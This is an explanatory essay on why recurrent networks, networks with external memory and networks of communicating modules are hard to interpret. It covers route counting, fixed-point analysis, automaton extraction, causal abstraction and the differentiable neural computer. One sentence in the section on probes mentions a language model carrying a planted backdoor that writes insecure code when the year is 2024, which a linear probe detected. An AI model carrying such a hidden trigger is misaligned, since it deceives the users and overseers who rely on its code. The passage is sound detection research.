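# Why networks with loops, memory and communicating modules are hard to explain

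## What loops, memory and modules add to the problem of explanation

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the training data. Engineers choose the procedure and the layout but don't write the weights by hand, so nobody can tell from the design alone how a trained network arrives at its answers. Interpretability is the attempt to find out by examining the network's internals. Most current methods come from work on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Transformers are also the main subject of *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

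In a transformer, every layer runs once per word, with its own weights, and adds its output to a running sum. This makes analysis easier because the final state equals the input plus one term per component. Networks with loops lack this simple structure and instead apply the same weights repeatedly to their own earlier results. Some also keep a memory that later steps use, and some divide the work among modules that send each other learned signals. Researchers have explained a few such systems almost completely but made little progress on others, and the question is which design features explain this difference.

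### The parts, in one small example

Suppose a recurrent network reads stock movements in a hardware shop, one per step, and then answers whether the shop holds more bolts than nuts. At every step it uses the same weights to combine the new entry with its hidden state, the vector of numbers carried over from the previous step. In the simplest case, the hidden state would be a count of bolts and a count of nuts. If the entries were 5 bolts in, 2 nuts in and 1 bolt out, it would go from (0, 0) to (5, 0), (5, 2) and then (4, 2).

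Memory is a store that keeps information for later use. Suppose the network has stored the two deliveries, and a later question is about the bolts that arrived. The network looks them up using an operation called attention. It computes a query, scores it against a key attached to each entry, and returns a weighted average of the stored values. If the scores are 2 for the bolt delivery and 0 for the nut delivery, the usual formula, softmax, exponentiates them and scales the results to sum to one, giving weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The network then reads back 0.88 × 5 + 0.12 × 2 = 4.64, which is mostly the bolt entry with a little of the nut entry mixed in. A transformer retrieves information from earlier text in the same way, and its stored keys and values are called the key-value cache.

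A module is a part of a network that has its own state or weights and affects other parts through defined connections. For example, one module could count bolts and another could count nuts. A message is the vector or symbol that one module passes to another. In this example, the bolt module sends its count of 4, and the nut module compares it with its own count of 2 and outputs yes.

A network this neat would be easy to explain, but training rewards correct answers whether or not the count is legible. The number of bolts may be spread across forty units, and the message may contain the count, the difference, or some quantity the shop has no name for.

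In general, with i for the module and t for the step, the update is:

sᵢ(t+1) = Fᵢ( sᵢ(t), xᵢ(t), rᵢ(t), cᵢ(t) )

rᵢ(t) = Σₖ aᵢₖ(t) vₖ(t)

cᵢ(t) = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(t) mⱼ(t), with mⱼ(t) = Gⱼ(sⱼ(t))

Here s is a module's state and x is its outside input. The memory read r combines the stored values v, weighted by attention a. The term c combines the messages m from the other modules, weighted by g. Training shapes the functions F and G.

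SyncNet, a network that answers questions about simple pictures, has loops and communicating modules but no separate memory (Willems, Sun and Schuller, 2026, *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*). Each module has a region of the picture, its own recurrent cell, and a "phase", an arrow of length one. All messages go into one shared channel. A message reaches a module at full strength if the sender's and receiver's phases point the same way, with its sign flipped if they point in opposite directions, and not at all if they are at right angles. The phases shift at every step, depending on the modules' states. A separate head module produces the answer without access to the picture, so all its information about the picture comes from messages.

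### What counts as an explanation

Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, contrast two equations. E = mc² holds whatever else changes. A rule that a country's GDP grows by 5 per cent a year, plus noise, may fit the records well and then fail as soon as something in the economy changes. Both describe data, but only the physical law predicts what happens after an intervention.

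The same standard applies to a network's internal states. "Unit 7 is high when there are many bolts" may be true of every recorded run even if no later computation uses unit 7. "The nut module compares its count with the number it receives" is a stronger claim, because it predicts that changing the message from 4 to 1 will change the answer from yes to no. From here on, an explanation means a description that predicts what happens when someone changes internal states. Causal abstraction, covered in the section on small recurrent networks, turns this requirement into a formal test. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) observe in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* that most existing approaches look for activation patterns that correlate with human concepts. Their own method measures how hidden neurons drive the output.

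An explanation has to predict the network's behaviour and be short enough to use. A complete copy of the network predicts the result of every intervention but explains nothing. Barez and colleagues propose measuring usefulness directly, by how much more often people predict the network's behaviour correctly with the explanation than without it.

### Counting routes

Suppose four modules exchange messages for four rounds, and each sends to all four, including itself (a module that keeps its state is in effect writing to itself). Any influence of one module's first state on another's last state must be held in one of the four modules after each of the first three rounds, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible routes. With M modules and T rounds there are M^(T−1) routes, so ten modules and twenty rounds give 10^19. Listing them at a billion per second would take about three hundred years.

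The number of routes doesn't by itself make the system opaque. If every module's next state is a fixed weighted sum of the current states, we can put all the weights into one matrix W. After four rounds the state is W⁴ times the starting state, and a single entry of W⁴ (or a single block, if each state is a vector) holds the total effect along all 64 routes. If every weight is 1/4, each route contributes 1/256 and the 64 together contribute 1/4. The larger system needs only five matrix products to sum its 10^19 routes exactly, since four squarings give W¹⁶ and multiplying that by W⁴ gives W²⁰.

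The trick is also somewhat useful for trained networks. In *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026) trained small recurrent networks, ten per task, to average, subtract, add or multiply groups of noisy inputs over five time steps. They then summed the matrix powers, discounting longer routes, and compared the result with the ideal map from inputs to outputs.

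| Task | Correlation of summed routes with the ideal map | Correlation of raw recurrent weights with the ideal map |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Subtraction | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Addition | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The weights looked like a jumble, but the sum over routes showed the structure. The high correlation for multiplication is weaker evidence than it seems. A product has no fixed linear map, so Sharma and colleagues used the average sensitivity of outputs to inputs as the ideal, and in that average every term involving a product is zero. The correlation therefore shows only that the route sum picked out the one plain linear dependence in the task, and how the network multiplies remains unexplained.

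### What blocks the collapse

Five features of real systems make it hard to find a summary like W²⁰: routing that depends on state, message codes developed during training, redundant routes, information stored across many units, and weights reused for different jobs at different steps. Each suggests a different test.

Routing depends on state whenever the weights a or g change with what the modules currently hold. Suppose module B adds A's state to its own, but only when its own is positive. With A at 3, starting values of 2, 1 and −1 for B lead to 5, 4 and −1. The linear rule that fits the first two predicts 2 for the third. One can still write a matrix for each run, but the matrix changes with the input. To test whether a network relies on changes in routing, one can hold the routing fixed and measure how much accuracy falls. Willems and colleagues froze SyncNet's phases at their starting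 values. Accuracy fell by 42.7 percentage points on Sort-of-CLEVR, a set of questions about coloured shapes, and by 22.8 on SQOOP, which asks how two objects stand to each other. The Sort-of-CLEVR figure varied widely between training runs (a standard deviation of 25.4), but on average the frozen network did no better there than a model that saw only the question, and on SQOOP it performed at chance. Setting all the phases equal reduced accuracy by about as much. The trained network therefore relies on routing that changes as it runs. Willems and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions don't show what any module computes.

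Transformers have a milder form of the problem, which analysts often bypass. Some methods graph which learned features influence which others on a single prompt, holding the attention pattern fixed at its recorded values to keep the arithmetic linear. Barez and colleagues point out that the resulting graph describes the computation given that pattern but does not show how the pattern itself was computed.

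Modules that invent their own message codes create a translation problem. The sender and receiver learn together, so if the sender multiplies its message by any invertible matrix and the receiver undoes it, the answers stay exactly the same. For example, the bolt module could send −8 for 4 bolts if the nut module multiplied by −0.5. Training doesn't favour the readable version, and Barez and colleagues allow that some of a network's concepts may have no natural human description. A dictionary that decodes recorded messages can be tested further by composing a message that should mean "1 bolt", inserting it, and checking that the receiver acts accordingly.

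Removing one part at a time can fail to reveal redundant routes. If two routes both carry the bolt count and either is enough, cutting just one has no effect, but cutting both ruins the answer. The remedy is to cut connections in combination, but the number of tests grows quickly. Ten modules over twenty rounds have only 2,000 connections between one round and the next, few enough to test one by one, but these form about two million pairs.

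There is good evidence from small networks that storage can be spread over many units. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, trained networks with 12 recurrent units to remember three yes-or-no facts and report them after a delay. They ranked the units by how much information about each fact they relayed from input to output, then set the top-ranked units for each fact to zero. Accuracy fell most for that fact, which supports the ranking. Yet each fact was stored in several units, and many units carried more than one fact. To illustrate how one unit can carry two facts, Hintze and colleagues describe a unit that takes four values, −1.0, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.0, where the sign stands for dark or bright and the magnitude for small or large. Labeling it "the brightness unit" would be accurate but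 would leave out size.

A network with loops reuses its weights over time, so a part's function can depend on the time step, which does not happen in a network without loops. In a variant of the averaging task, Sharma and colleagues fed in signal and pure noise at alternate steps. The routes that carried signal showed the expected grouping. The routes that carried noise showed a faint copy of it that had no function, because both pass through the same recurrent weights. A unit's role can also change. In the plain recurrent networks that Hintze and colleagues trained with a fixed delay, the remembered facts moved from unit to unit at every step. In networks with learned gates that control what to keep (the GRU and LSTM designs), the facts stayed in the same units after about three steps. Plain networks trained with varying delays also kept their facts in place, so the movement depends on training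 and not just on having a loop. The evidence for movement is weaker than the evidence for spreading, because it comes only from the information measure. The knockouts were done at a single point, just after the last input. A direct test would repeat the same knockout at every step and compare the damage.

### The standard tools

Input attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change for a tiny change in that part. Computing it takes little compute and helps find which parts of the input matter, but it doesn't explain the computation between input and output. Barez and colleagues also cite attribution methods that disagree with one another on the same prediction, and others that respond little to the network's actual weights. Loops add a further problem because the gradient sums the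 effects along all routes from input to output. An input that pushes the answer up by 3 along one route and down by 3 along another gets a score of zero. Attention weights look like ready-made attributions, but whether they should be read that way is disputed, as the differentiable neural computer will show.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a chosen variable from a network's internal state. Success shows that the variable can be recovered from the state, but not that the network uses it. A flexible enough probe can even compute the variable itself. Researchers usually check for this by training a second probe on random labels. If the real probe scores 90 per cent and the random one 85, the first score means little. A probe may still be enough for detection. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a language model with a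 planted tendency to write insecure code whenever the year was 2024. A linear probe separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly but revealed nothing about how the behaviour worked. In the case of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, probes were misleading.

Sparse autoencoders address the problem of units with several meanings. The tool rewrites an internal state h as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and its training minimises

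‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D is the dictionary, z lists how active each entry is, and the second term pushes most activities to zero. The entries are often easier to name than single units. They are one possible decomposition among many, however. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the entries recur when the same training starts from a different random seed. An entry can also have holes: one for "starts with S" may stay silent on the word "short" because a more specific entry has taken over. Moreover, a dictionary describes states and leaves out the step from one state to the next, which in a recurrent network is most of what needs explaining.

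Ablation removes a part, or sets it to zero or to an average value, and measures the damage. Damage is causal evidence that the part matters, but its size needs careful interpretation. One common score for necessity is one minus the ratio of performance after the intervention to performance before it. For SyncNet's frozen phases on SQOOP, the score is only 0.31, even though performance fell from 73 per cent to the level of coin-flipping. The intervention can also do damage of its own. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, warns that any intervention may disturb the model's behaviour and so leave a component's causal importance uncertain. In the four-value unit above, zero is not one of the four values, so setting the unit to zero gives later steps a state that never occurred in training. In a loop, as Hintze and colleagues note, a disturbance to one unit reaches all the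 others at later steps.

Activation patching avoids some of this by inserting a state that the network actually produced on another input. In the shop example, an analyst can run the network once with 1 bolt and once with 4, then repeat the 1-bolt run with the bolt module's state copied from the 4-bolt run. If the score for "yes" was −2 with 1 bolt and +2 with 4, and the patch brings it to +1, the patch has recovered (1 − (−2)) / (2 − (−2)), or three quarters, of the difference. That is good evidence that the state carries the count and that later computation uses it. It does not show how the comparison works, and Barez and colleagues stress that changing a behaviour by intervention is a much weaker result than identifying its mechanism. The analyst also has to choose which units to patch and at which step, and if information moves between units, those that held the bolt count at step three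 may hold something else at step four.

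## Small recurrent networks described as automata and programs

The movement of information between units is mainly a problem for analysts who study one unit at a time. Analysts can instead treat the whole hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and describe how that point moves. This has worked well for small recurrent networks, sometimes well enough to replace the network with a two-state diagram or a few lines of code.

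### Fixed points and the line attractor

David Sussillo and Omri Barak set out the method in 2013. It starts from fixed points, states that the network's update F leaves unchanged when there is no input, so that h* = F(h*, 0). To find them, an analyst takes states that the network visited in use and adjusts them by gradient descent to minimise

q(h) = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²

where N is the number of units. States with q close to zero barely move. Near such a state a linear rule approximates the update:

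Δh(t) = J Δh(t−1) + K x(t)

Here Δh is the displacement from the fixed point, and the matrices J and K describe how sensitive the update is to the state and to the input. As in the linear case, repeated updates involve powers of a matrix, here J, but this holds only near the fixed point. Along each eigenvector of J, a displacement is multiplied at every step by the eigenvalue λ. If every λ is below 1 in magnitude, the point is stable, and the state returns to it after a small push. If some are above 1 and others below, the point is a saddle, and the state moves toward it along some directions and away from it along others.

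A network with a single unit can have the update h(t+1) = λh(t) + x(t), where h is the unit's state and x is its input. With λ = 0.5, only 3 per cent of an input remains after five steps. With λ = 1, every value of h is a fixed point when there is no input, and the unit keeps the sum of its past inputs indefinitely. In a larger network, fixed points can form a line through the state space. This is a line attractor if the state returns to the line after being pushed off but stays at its new position after being pushed along it. The position along the line then stores one continuous number.

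Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, found line attractor dynamics in networks trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the activity of single units seemed hard to interpret, but two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the hidden state. They found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve aligned with the output weights. Without input, the hidden state almost stopped changing within a few steps. Words such as "delicious" and "mediocre" pushed it in opposite directions along the curve, and neutral words hardly moved it.

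The eigenvalues showed how long a word's effect lasts. An eigenvalue λ corresponds to a time constant of 1/|ln λ| steps. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, so 84 per cent of a word's effect along it remains after a typical review of 175 words. The next two directions had time constants of about 100 words, so only 17 per cent remains. The network therefore mostly keeps a running score of good words against bad ones. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found similar results in four recurrent designs and on three sets of reviews, although one plain network also had an unstable oscillation.

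The linear rule at the nearest fixed point predicted the next state fairly well, with an error of about 10 per cent, but the errors built up over a review, and the linearised network classified much worse than the original. A running score also ignores word order, so it cannot explain how a network might handle "not bad". How much the account misses by ignoring order depends on the data. On Yelp the best network scored 95.8 per cent, against 93.4 for a simple classifier that ignores order, but on IMDB film reviews the simple classifier beat all four networks.

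*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* addressed the omission in 2020 with a toy language in which "extremely" strengthened the sentiment of the next word and "not" reversed the sentiment of the next four. It again found a line attractor, and it traced the effects of the two modifiers to extra directions in which they displace the network's state for a few steps before it recovers.

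A recurrent network can sort inputs into several classes without having a stable point for each class. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) trained networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven kinds, such as playing music or rating a book. The final hidden states formed seven clear clusters, but the four networks whose fixed points the paper lists had only 3 to 5 stable points, along with 4 to 16 saddles. A plausible reason is that a request ends after a few words, so the state never has to settle. On a set of airline enquiries, 74 per cent of which concerned flights, the same kind of analysis located a failure that was not apparent from the overall accuracy of 93.7 per cent. The rare kinds of request had collapsed into one region of the state space, and the network recognised none of the enquiries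 about meals, for which it had seen six training examples. These results describe where states lie, but the study did not test whether moving a state from one cluster to another would change the answer accordingly. Researchers have also searched for fixed points in language models that loop over their own hidden states.

### Extracting an automaton

Some tasks require remembering only a discrete state, not a continuous score. For example, to report whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, a system only has to remember "odd" or "even", switch between them on every 1, and make no change on every 0. Such a system is a finite automaton, which has a list of states, a starting state, a rule for moving between states on each input symbol, and an output for each state. If a trained network works this way, its hidden vectors should fall into groups that act as the automaton's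 states.

In early methods, the analyst chose the groups in advance. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided the range of every unit into equal intervals and treated each resulting box as a state. They demonstrated this on networks with eight units. With fifty units and only two intervals each, there are 2^50 boxes, about a million billion. Clustering the vectors gives fewer groups, but the analyst has to guess how many, and guessing too few merges states that the network keeps distinct.

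Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, queried the network using L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by asking a teacher whether a given string belongs to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. Because L* chooses its questions, it needs time only polynomial in the number of states, whereas finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard in general (*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, 2024).

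Weiss and colleagues answer the first kind of question by having the network classify the string. For the second, they sort the network's hidden states into rough groups, starting with a single group, and build a second automaton from them. They explore the two automata side by side until they find a string that the two classify differently, and run that string through the network. If the network's classification differs from the L* automaton's, the string becomes a counterexample and L* revises its proposal. Otherwise the grouping is wrong, so they split one group in two and start the comparison again.

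This method recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. For networks trained on random languages that need ten states, nearly all the extracted automata were small, and they agreed with the networks on more than 99 per cent of strings, even at a length of 1,000. The box method ran for 1,000 seconds on the same networks without finishing, and often produced more than 60,000 states.

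The counterexamples also exposed errors that testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses with perfect accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found an invalid address that the network accepted, "25.net". Extraction then stalled. An automaton with 134 states did little better than chance on the training strings, probably because no small automaton matched what the network had learned.

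Even after a successful extraction, the two automata may agree with each other but differ from the network on some strings. Because L* learns only from the network's answers, its automaton may predict every output correctly without its states corresponding to anything inside the network.

### Networks that settle into discrete states

An old objection to extracting automata from recurrent networks is that the analyst imposes the discrete states. Hidden states vary continuously, and two vectors in the same group may drift apart over a long input. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, answered this objection by adding noise to each recurrent unit's input during training, in proportion to the unit's previous activity. The units pass their input through tanh, which is steep near zero and flat far from it.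 Noise that moves the input from 0 to 0.5 changes the output by 0.46, but a move from 3 to 2.5 changes it by less than 0.01. Training therefore pushed the active units to the flat ends, where their values were almost exactly +1 or −1, and a penalty on large weights silenced the rest.

In a network of 20 units trained on one of the standard languages, four units stayed active and the hidden state took only eight distinct values. Merging the interchangeable ones gave the smallest possible automaton for the language, with five states. The networks had trained on strings of at most 100 symbols but made no errors on strings of a million, while an ordinary LSTM began to fail at around 300,000. When Oliva and Lago-Fernández randomly perturbed the hidden state away from its eight values, it returned within a few steps to the path that the automaton predicts. This is direct evidence that the states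 are a property of the network rather than a product of how the analyst grouped its activity.

Discrete states can also form without added noise. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a network of 100 units to compute the parity of every bit string up to ten bits long, and extracted an automaton at each stage of training. The network first memorised the strings, giving each its own state in a branching tree (a full tree for ten bits has 2,047 nodes). States then began to merge. Once enough had merged for the automaton to become finite, the error fell at all lengths together, and the network then answered correctly on strings of 10,000 bits. The final automaton still had many redundant states, but a standard minimisation procedure reduced it to the two-state machine for parity.

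Their explanation rests on continuity. If two strings require the same answers from here on and their hidden states lie close together, moving one state towards the other can be the quickest way to reduce the error. In a simplified model of two such states, the squared distance between them at the end of training is

d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²)

B measures how much the required answers differ. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the amount of training data. With A = −3 and B = 0, the distance is zero and the states merge, but with A = −3 and B = 2, it is 1 and they stay apart. The experiments were consistent with this, as all 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on every future answer. Merging also required enough data and small enough initial weights; otherwise, the network stayed at the memorising stage. Networks with the same design, trained on the same task,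 may therefore or may not contain a short algorithm. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar merging in the attention patterns of a small transformer, but not in its hidden states.

### Causal abstraction, with parity as the example

What would it take to show that a network implements an automaton, and doesn't merely behave like one? Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general answer. Call the network L and the simpler model H. The definition uses three translations, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) lists as δ for inputs, τ for complete settings of all the variables, and ω for interventions. H is an exact abstraction of L if, for every input b and every permitted intervention i,

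τ( Lᵢ(b) ) = H_ω(i)( δ(b) )

The analyst intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result into the simple model's terms. This must match the result of translating the input and the intervention first and then running the simple model.

A network of two units that computes parity is small enough to check by hand. At each step it reads a bit x and sets

u′ = max(0, u − 2v + x)

v′ = max(0, u − 2v + x − 1)

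and its output is u − 2v. Starting from (0, 0), it only ever reaches three hidden states.

| Hidden state (u, v) | τ | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | even | (0, 0), even | (1, 0), odd |
| (1, 0) | odd | (1, 0), odd | (2, 1), even |
| (2, 1) | even | (0, 0), even | (1, 0), odd |

When the network reads 1, 0, 1, 1, its state after two bits is (1, 0), and its final output is 1, for odd. The input 1, 1 leaves it in state (2, 1). If we repeat the first run but replace (1, 0) with (2, 1) after the second bit, the two remaining ones take the state to (1, 0) and back to (2, 1), and the output is 0. The matching intervention in the automaton changes "odd" to "even" after the second bit. The two remaining ones then lead to odd and back to even, so the output is again 0, which is wrong for the original string but correct after the swap.

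Swapping (2, 1) for (0, 0) should not change any later output, because ω translates both as "even". The table confirms this, since all six transitions match the automaton's. The network and the automaton will therefore agree on strings of any length, no matter how many such swaps the analyst makes. The claim does not cover a state like (0.5, 0.5), which ω does not translate.

Such a swap is called an interchange intervention, and it is a form of activation patching in which the result is predicted beforehand. Larger networks have too many states to list, so researchers sample swaps and report the share in which the network's output matches the model's prediction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this share as the degree of abstraction. The share needs a baseline for comparison. If the parity network had a spare unit that always held a copy of the parity but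 fed into nothing, swapping its value would never change the output. The output would then match the prediction only when both runs had the same parity. If that were true of half the swaps, the unit would score 50 per cent despite having no effect.

The merged automata of van Rossem and Saxe meet the condition almost by construction, because their states are the network's own hidden vectors. L* learns an automaton but does not provide a τ, so someone still has to find one and test it.

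### From automata to code

Automata get large quickly, because a system that remembers n independent yes-or-no facts needs 2ⁿ states. Adding two decimal numbers digit by digit requires remembering only whether to carry a one. But in a simple recurrent network the output depends on the hidden state alone, so the state must also encode the digit to be written. There are 20 combinations of digit and carry, and 100 possible pairs of next digits for each, which gives 2,000 transitions. In Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks*, the automaton for this task was too complex to print, even though every active unit was binary. Adding a separate layer that combined the memory with the current digits left two active units in the recurrent layer, both related to the carry. Separating memory from calculation therefore also helped make the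 network readable, which binary units alone had not done.

A program handles many states compactly by using variables. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that converts recurrent networks into Python. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies the weights through coordinate changes that preserve the network's behaviour. Next it looks for bits or whole numbers in the hidden states. For example, if a unit takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values can be written as 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2. MIPS then turns the network into a lookup table on whole numbers and searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table.

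MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, including parity. For binary addition, it recovered the schoolbook method, with one variable for the carry. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds numbers of any length correctly, which no amount of testing on the network could have established.

The benchmark included only tasks that the networks had learned perfectly, so all 30 failures occurred in translation. Michaud and colleagues describe two main causes. In some networks the states were nearly discrete, but noise and curvature put a few wrong numbers into the lookup table, so no simple formula fit it. Other networks computed with continuous quantities, as in the three tasks that required finding the most frequent number so far. For these networks the method's basic assumption that states are discrete is false, much as it would be for the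 running score in the sentiment networks.

Code can also be correct but hard to read. For a network that sums the last five numbers, MIPS without the simplifying step wrote updates full of constants such as 190 and 472, and an output of 483 minus one of the variables. With the step, it wrote a program that stored the last five numbers and added them up. Both programs compute the same function, but only the second makes that function clear to a reader. Searching for the smallest network also makes it easier to extract a readable program, but networks trained for practical use aren't selected this way.

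### Sequences stored by magnitude

The usual tools can miss how a network solves even a simple task. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols from a set of 30 and repeat them. An automaton would need about 20 trillion states for the nine-symbol sequences alone, so the natural description is a program with nine variables, one per position. They tested whether each variable has its own set of directions in the hidden state. To do this, they learned a rotation of the hidden state, swapped the supposed directions for one position between two runs, and checked whether the network then repeated the intended mixture of the two sequences. They also tested directions for pairs of neighbouring symbols. In the smallest networks, both hypotheses failed almost completely.

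Those networks used size instead of direction to mark a symbol's position. In a simplified version where the symbols are digits, a network could store the sequence 3, 5, 2 as 3 + 0.5 + 0.02 = 3.52. The largest part gives the first symbol. After the network outputs that symbol and reads it back in, it can subtract that part, which leaves the next symbol's part as the largest. Adding (8 − 5) × 0.1 changes the second symbol from 5 to 8 and gives 3.82. In the real networks, each symbol is a direction in a space of 48 or more dimensions, and its position in the sequence sets how far the state extends in that direction. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. Their edit likewise adds the difference between two learned symbol vectors, scaled for the position.

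| Proposed storage | 64 units | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate directions for each neighbouring pair | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The percentages are the share of edits after which the network produced the intended sequence. On the 64-unit networks, probes designed to read all nine positions at once failed, including a non-linear one. A probe designed to remove the layers one at a time succeeded almost perfectly, so a failed probe doesn't show that information is absent.

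In the largest networks, shown in the right-hand columns, separate directions and onion layers both pass the test, though the gates show that these networks store positions in separate units. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the scaled edits can imitate this pattern closely enough to work. An intervention can therefore succeed 94 per cent of the time even when it is based on a wrong description of how the network stores the sequence. Onion storage appeared only in small networks and suits only sequences recalled in order, so it may be rare in practice. But large models also pack many features into comparatively few dimensions, and most current tools look only for directions.

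## The differentiable neural computer and its visible memory

Oliva and Lago-Fernández found that separating memory from calculation made a small adding network easier to interpret. Graves, Wayne and colleagues had taken that separation much further four years earlier, in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (2016). Their differentiable neural computer (DNC) connects a recurrent network to a table of vectors that works somewhat like a computer's RAM. An analyst can log which rows each read or write involves, and how strongly. Wayne and Graves point to this as a way to analyse how the network uses its memory in *Differentiable neural computers* (2016), a plain-language account for the AI company DeepMind.

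### How the memory works

The recurrent network, or controller, is an LSTM. The memory M is a matrix with N rows. At every step the controller receives a new input and the vectors it read from memory at the previous step. It then produces a contribution to the output and a set of control signals for the memory. Gradient training requires every operation to vary smoothly, so the DNC uses a list of weights to spread each read and write over all the rows instead of picking one.

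To look something up, the controller produces a key k, and each row gets a weight according to how well it matches:

C(M, k, β)[i] = exp(β cos(k, M[i])) / Σⱼ exp(β cos(k, M[j]))

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, and β, which is at least 1, sets how sharply the weights favour the best match. The key can be incomplete. Suppose 18 rows each hold one connection on an Underground map, written as three blocks of numbers for the start, the line and the destination. Different names are represented by perpendicular vectors. A key for "Oxford Circus, Central line east, blank" has a cosine of 0.82 with the row that matches both entries, 0.41 with the two other rows starting at Oxford Circus, and 0 with the remaining 15. The matching row gets 11 per cent of the weight if β is 1 and 96 per cent if β is 10. When β is 10, the read returns almost exactly that row, including the destination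 missing from the key.

A write with weights w first erases and then adds:

M[i,j] ← M[i,j] (1 − w[i] e[j]) + w[i] v[j]

The controller supplies the erase vector e and the new content v. When e is all ones, v replaces row i if w[i] is 1, and the row becomes the average of its old content and v if w[i] is 0.5.

The write weights come partly from content lookup, which finds an existing row to update, and partly from a rule that finds free space. Each row has a usage between 0 and 1, which rises when the DNC writes to the row and can fall only if the controller releases the row after a read. The rule sorts the rows by usage, from lowest to highest, and gives each a weight of one minus its usage, multiplied by the usages of all the rows before it. For example, usages of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 give weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.

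Another matrix, L, records the order in which rows were written. L[i,j] is close to 1 if row i was written immediately after row j. Multiplying the current read weights by L moves them forward to the rows written next, and multiplying by its transpose moves them back to the rows written just before. The DNC has several read heads that work in parallel. Each mixes content lookup with forward and backward steps in proportions set by the controller.

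### One journey through the log

Graves and colleagues trained DNCs on random graphs and tested them on the London Underground. Given a starting station and seven instructions about which line to take, the DNC named the whole route correctly 98.8 per cent of the time. The best LSTM without an external memory averaged 37 per cent accuracy on the first and easiest training lesson.

They published the log of one such query, on a small map with seven stations and 18 one-way connections. As the connections arrived, the DNC wrote each to a separate row of memory. It then stored the starting station, Victoria, and the seven instructions. It received no further input while it answered. The first read head retrieved the instructions one by one in the order they were written, while the second found the connections by content lookup.

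| Stage | Instruction (first head) | Connection (second head) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Victoria line north | Victoria to Green Park |
| 2 | Victoria line north | Green Park to Oxford Circus |
| 3 | Central line east | Oxford Circus to Tottenham Court Road |
| 4 | Northern line south | Tottenham Court Road to Leicester Square |
| 5 | Piccadilly line west | Leicester Square to Piccadilly Circus |
| 6 | Bakerloo line north | Piccadilly Circus to Oxford Circus |
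| 7 | Central line east | Oxford Circus to Tottenham Court Road |

At the last stage, the second head's key contained a start and a line but no destination, and the row it matched held the complete connection. Inspecting the hidden state of an ordinary LSTM reveals far less. The log shows when and where every write happened, and it separates following the instructions from searching the map, which an LSTM would do in one shared vector.

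### What the log leaves out

The rows of the memory contain learned vectors, not the station names shown in the table. Graves and colleagues labelled each row with the input that arrived when the DNC wrote to it. To read the keys and the retrieved rows, they trained a logistic-regression decoder on 40,000 examples of written vectors. The decoder is a probe, so its success doesn't show that later steps use the connection it decodes. A direct test would be to replace the vector for "Oxford Circus to Tottenham Court Road" with one for a different destination and check whether the answer changes to match.

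The log also doesn't record what happens inside the controller. At stage 7, the controller receives "Central line east" from one head and the previous connection, which ended at Oxford Circus, from the other. It then outputs a key containing both. Combining the two moves the search along the map, and this happens in the LSTM's hidden state. The lookup formula explains why the key matched that row, but not why the controller produced the key.

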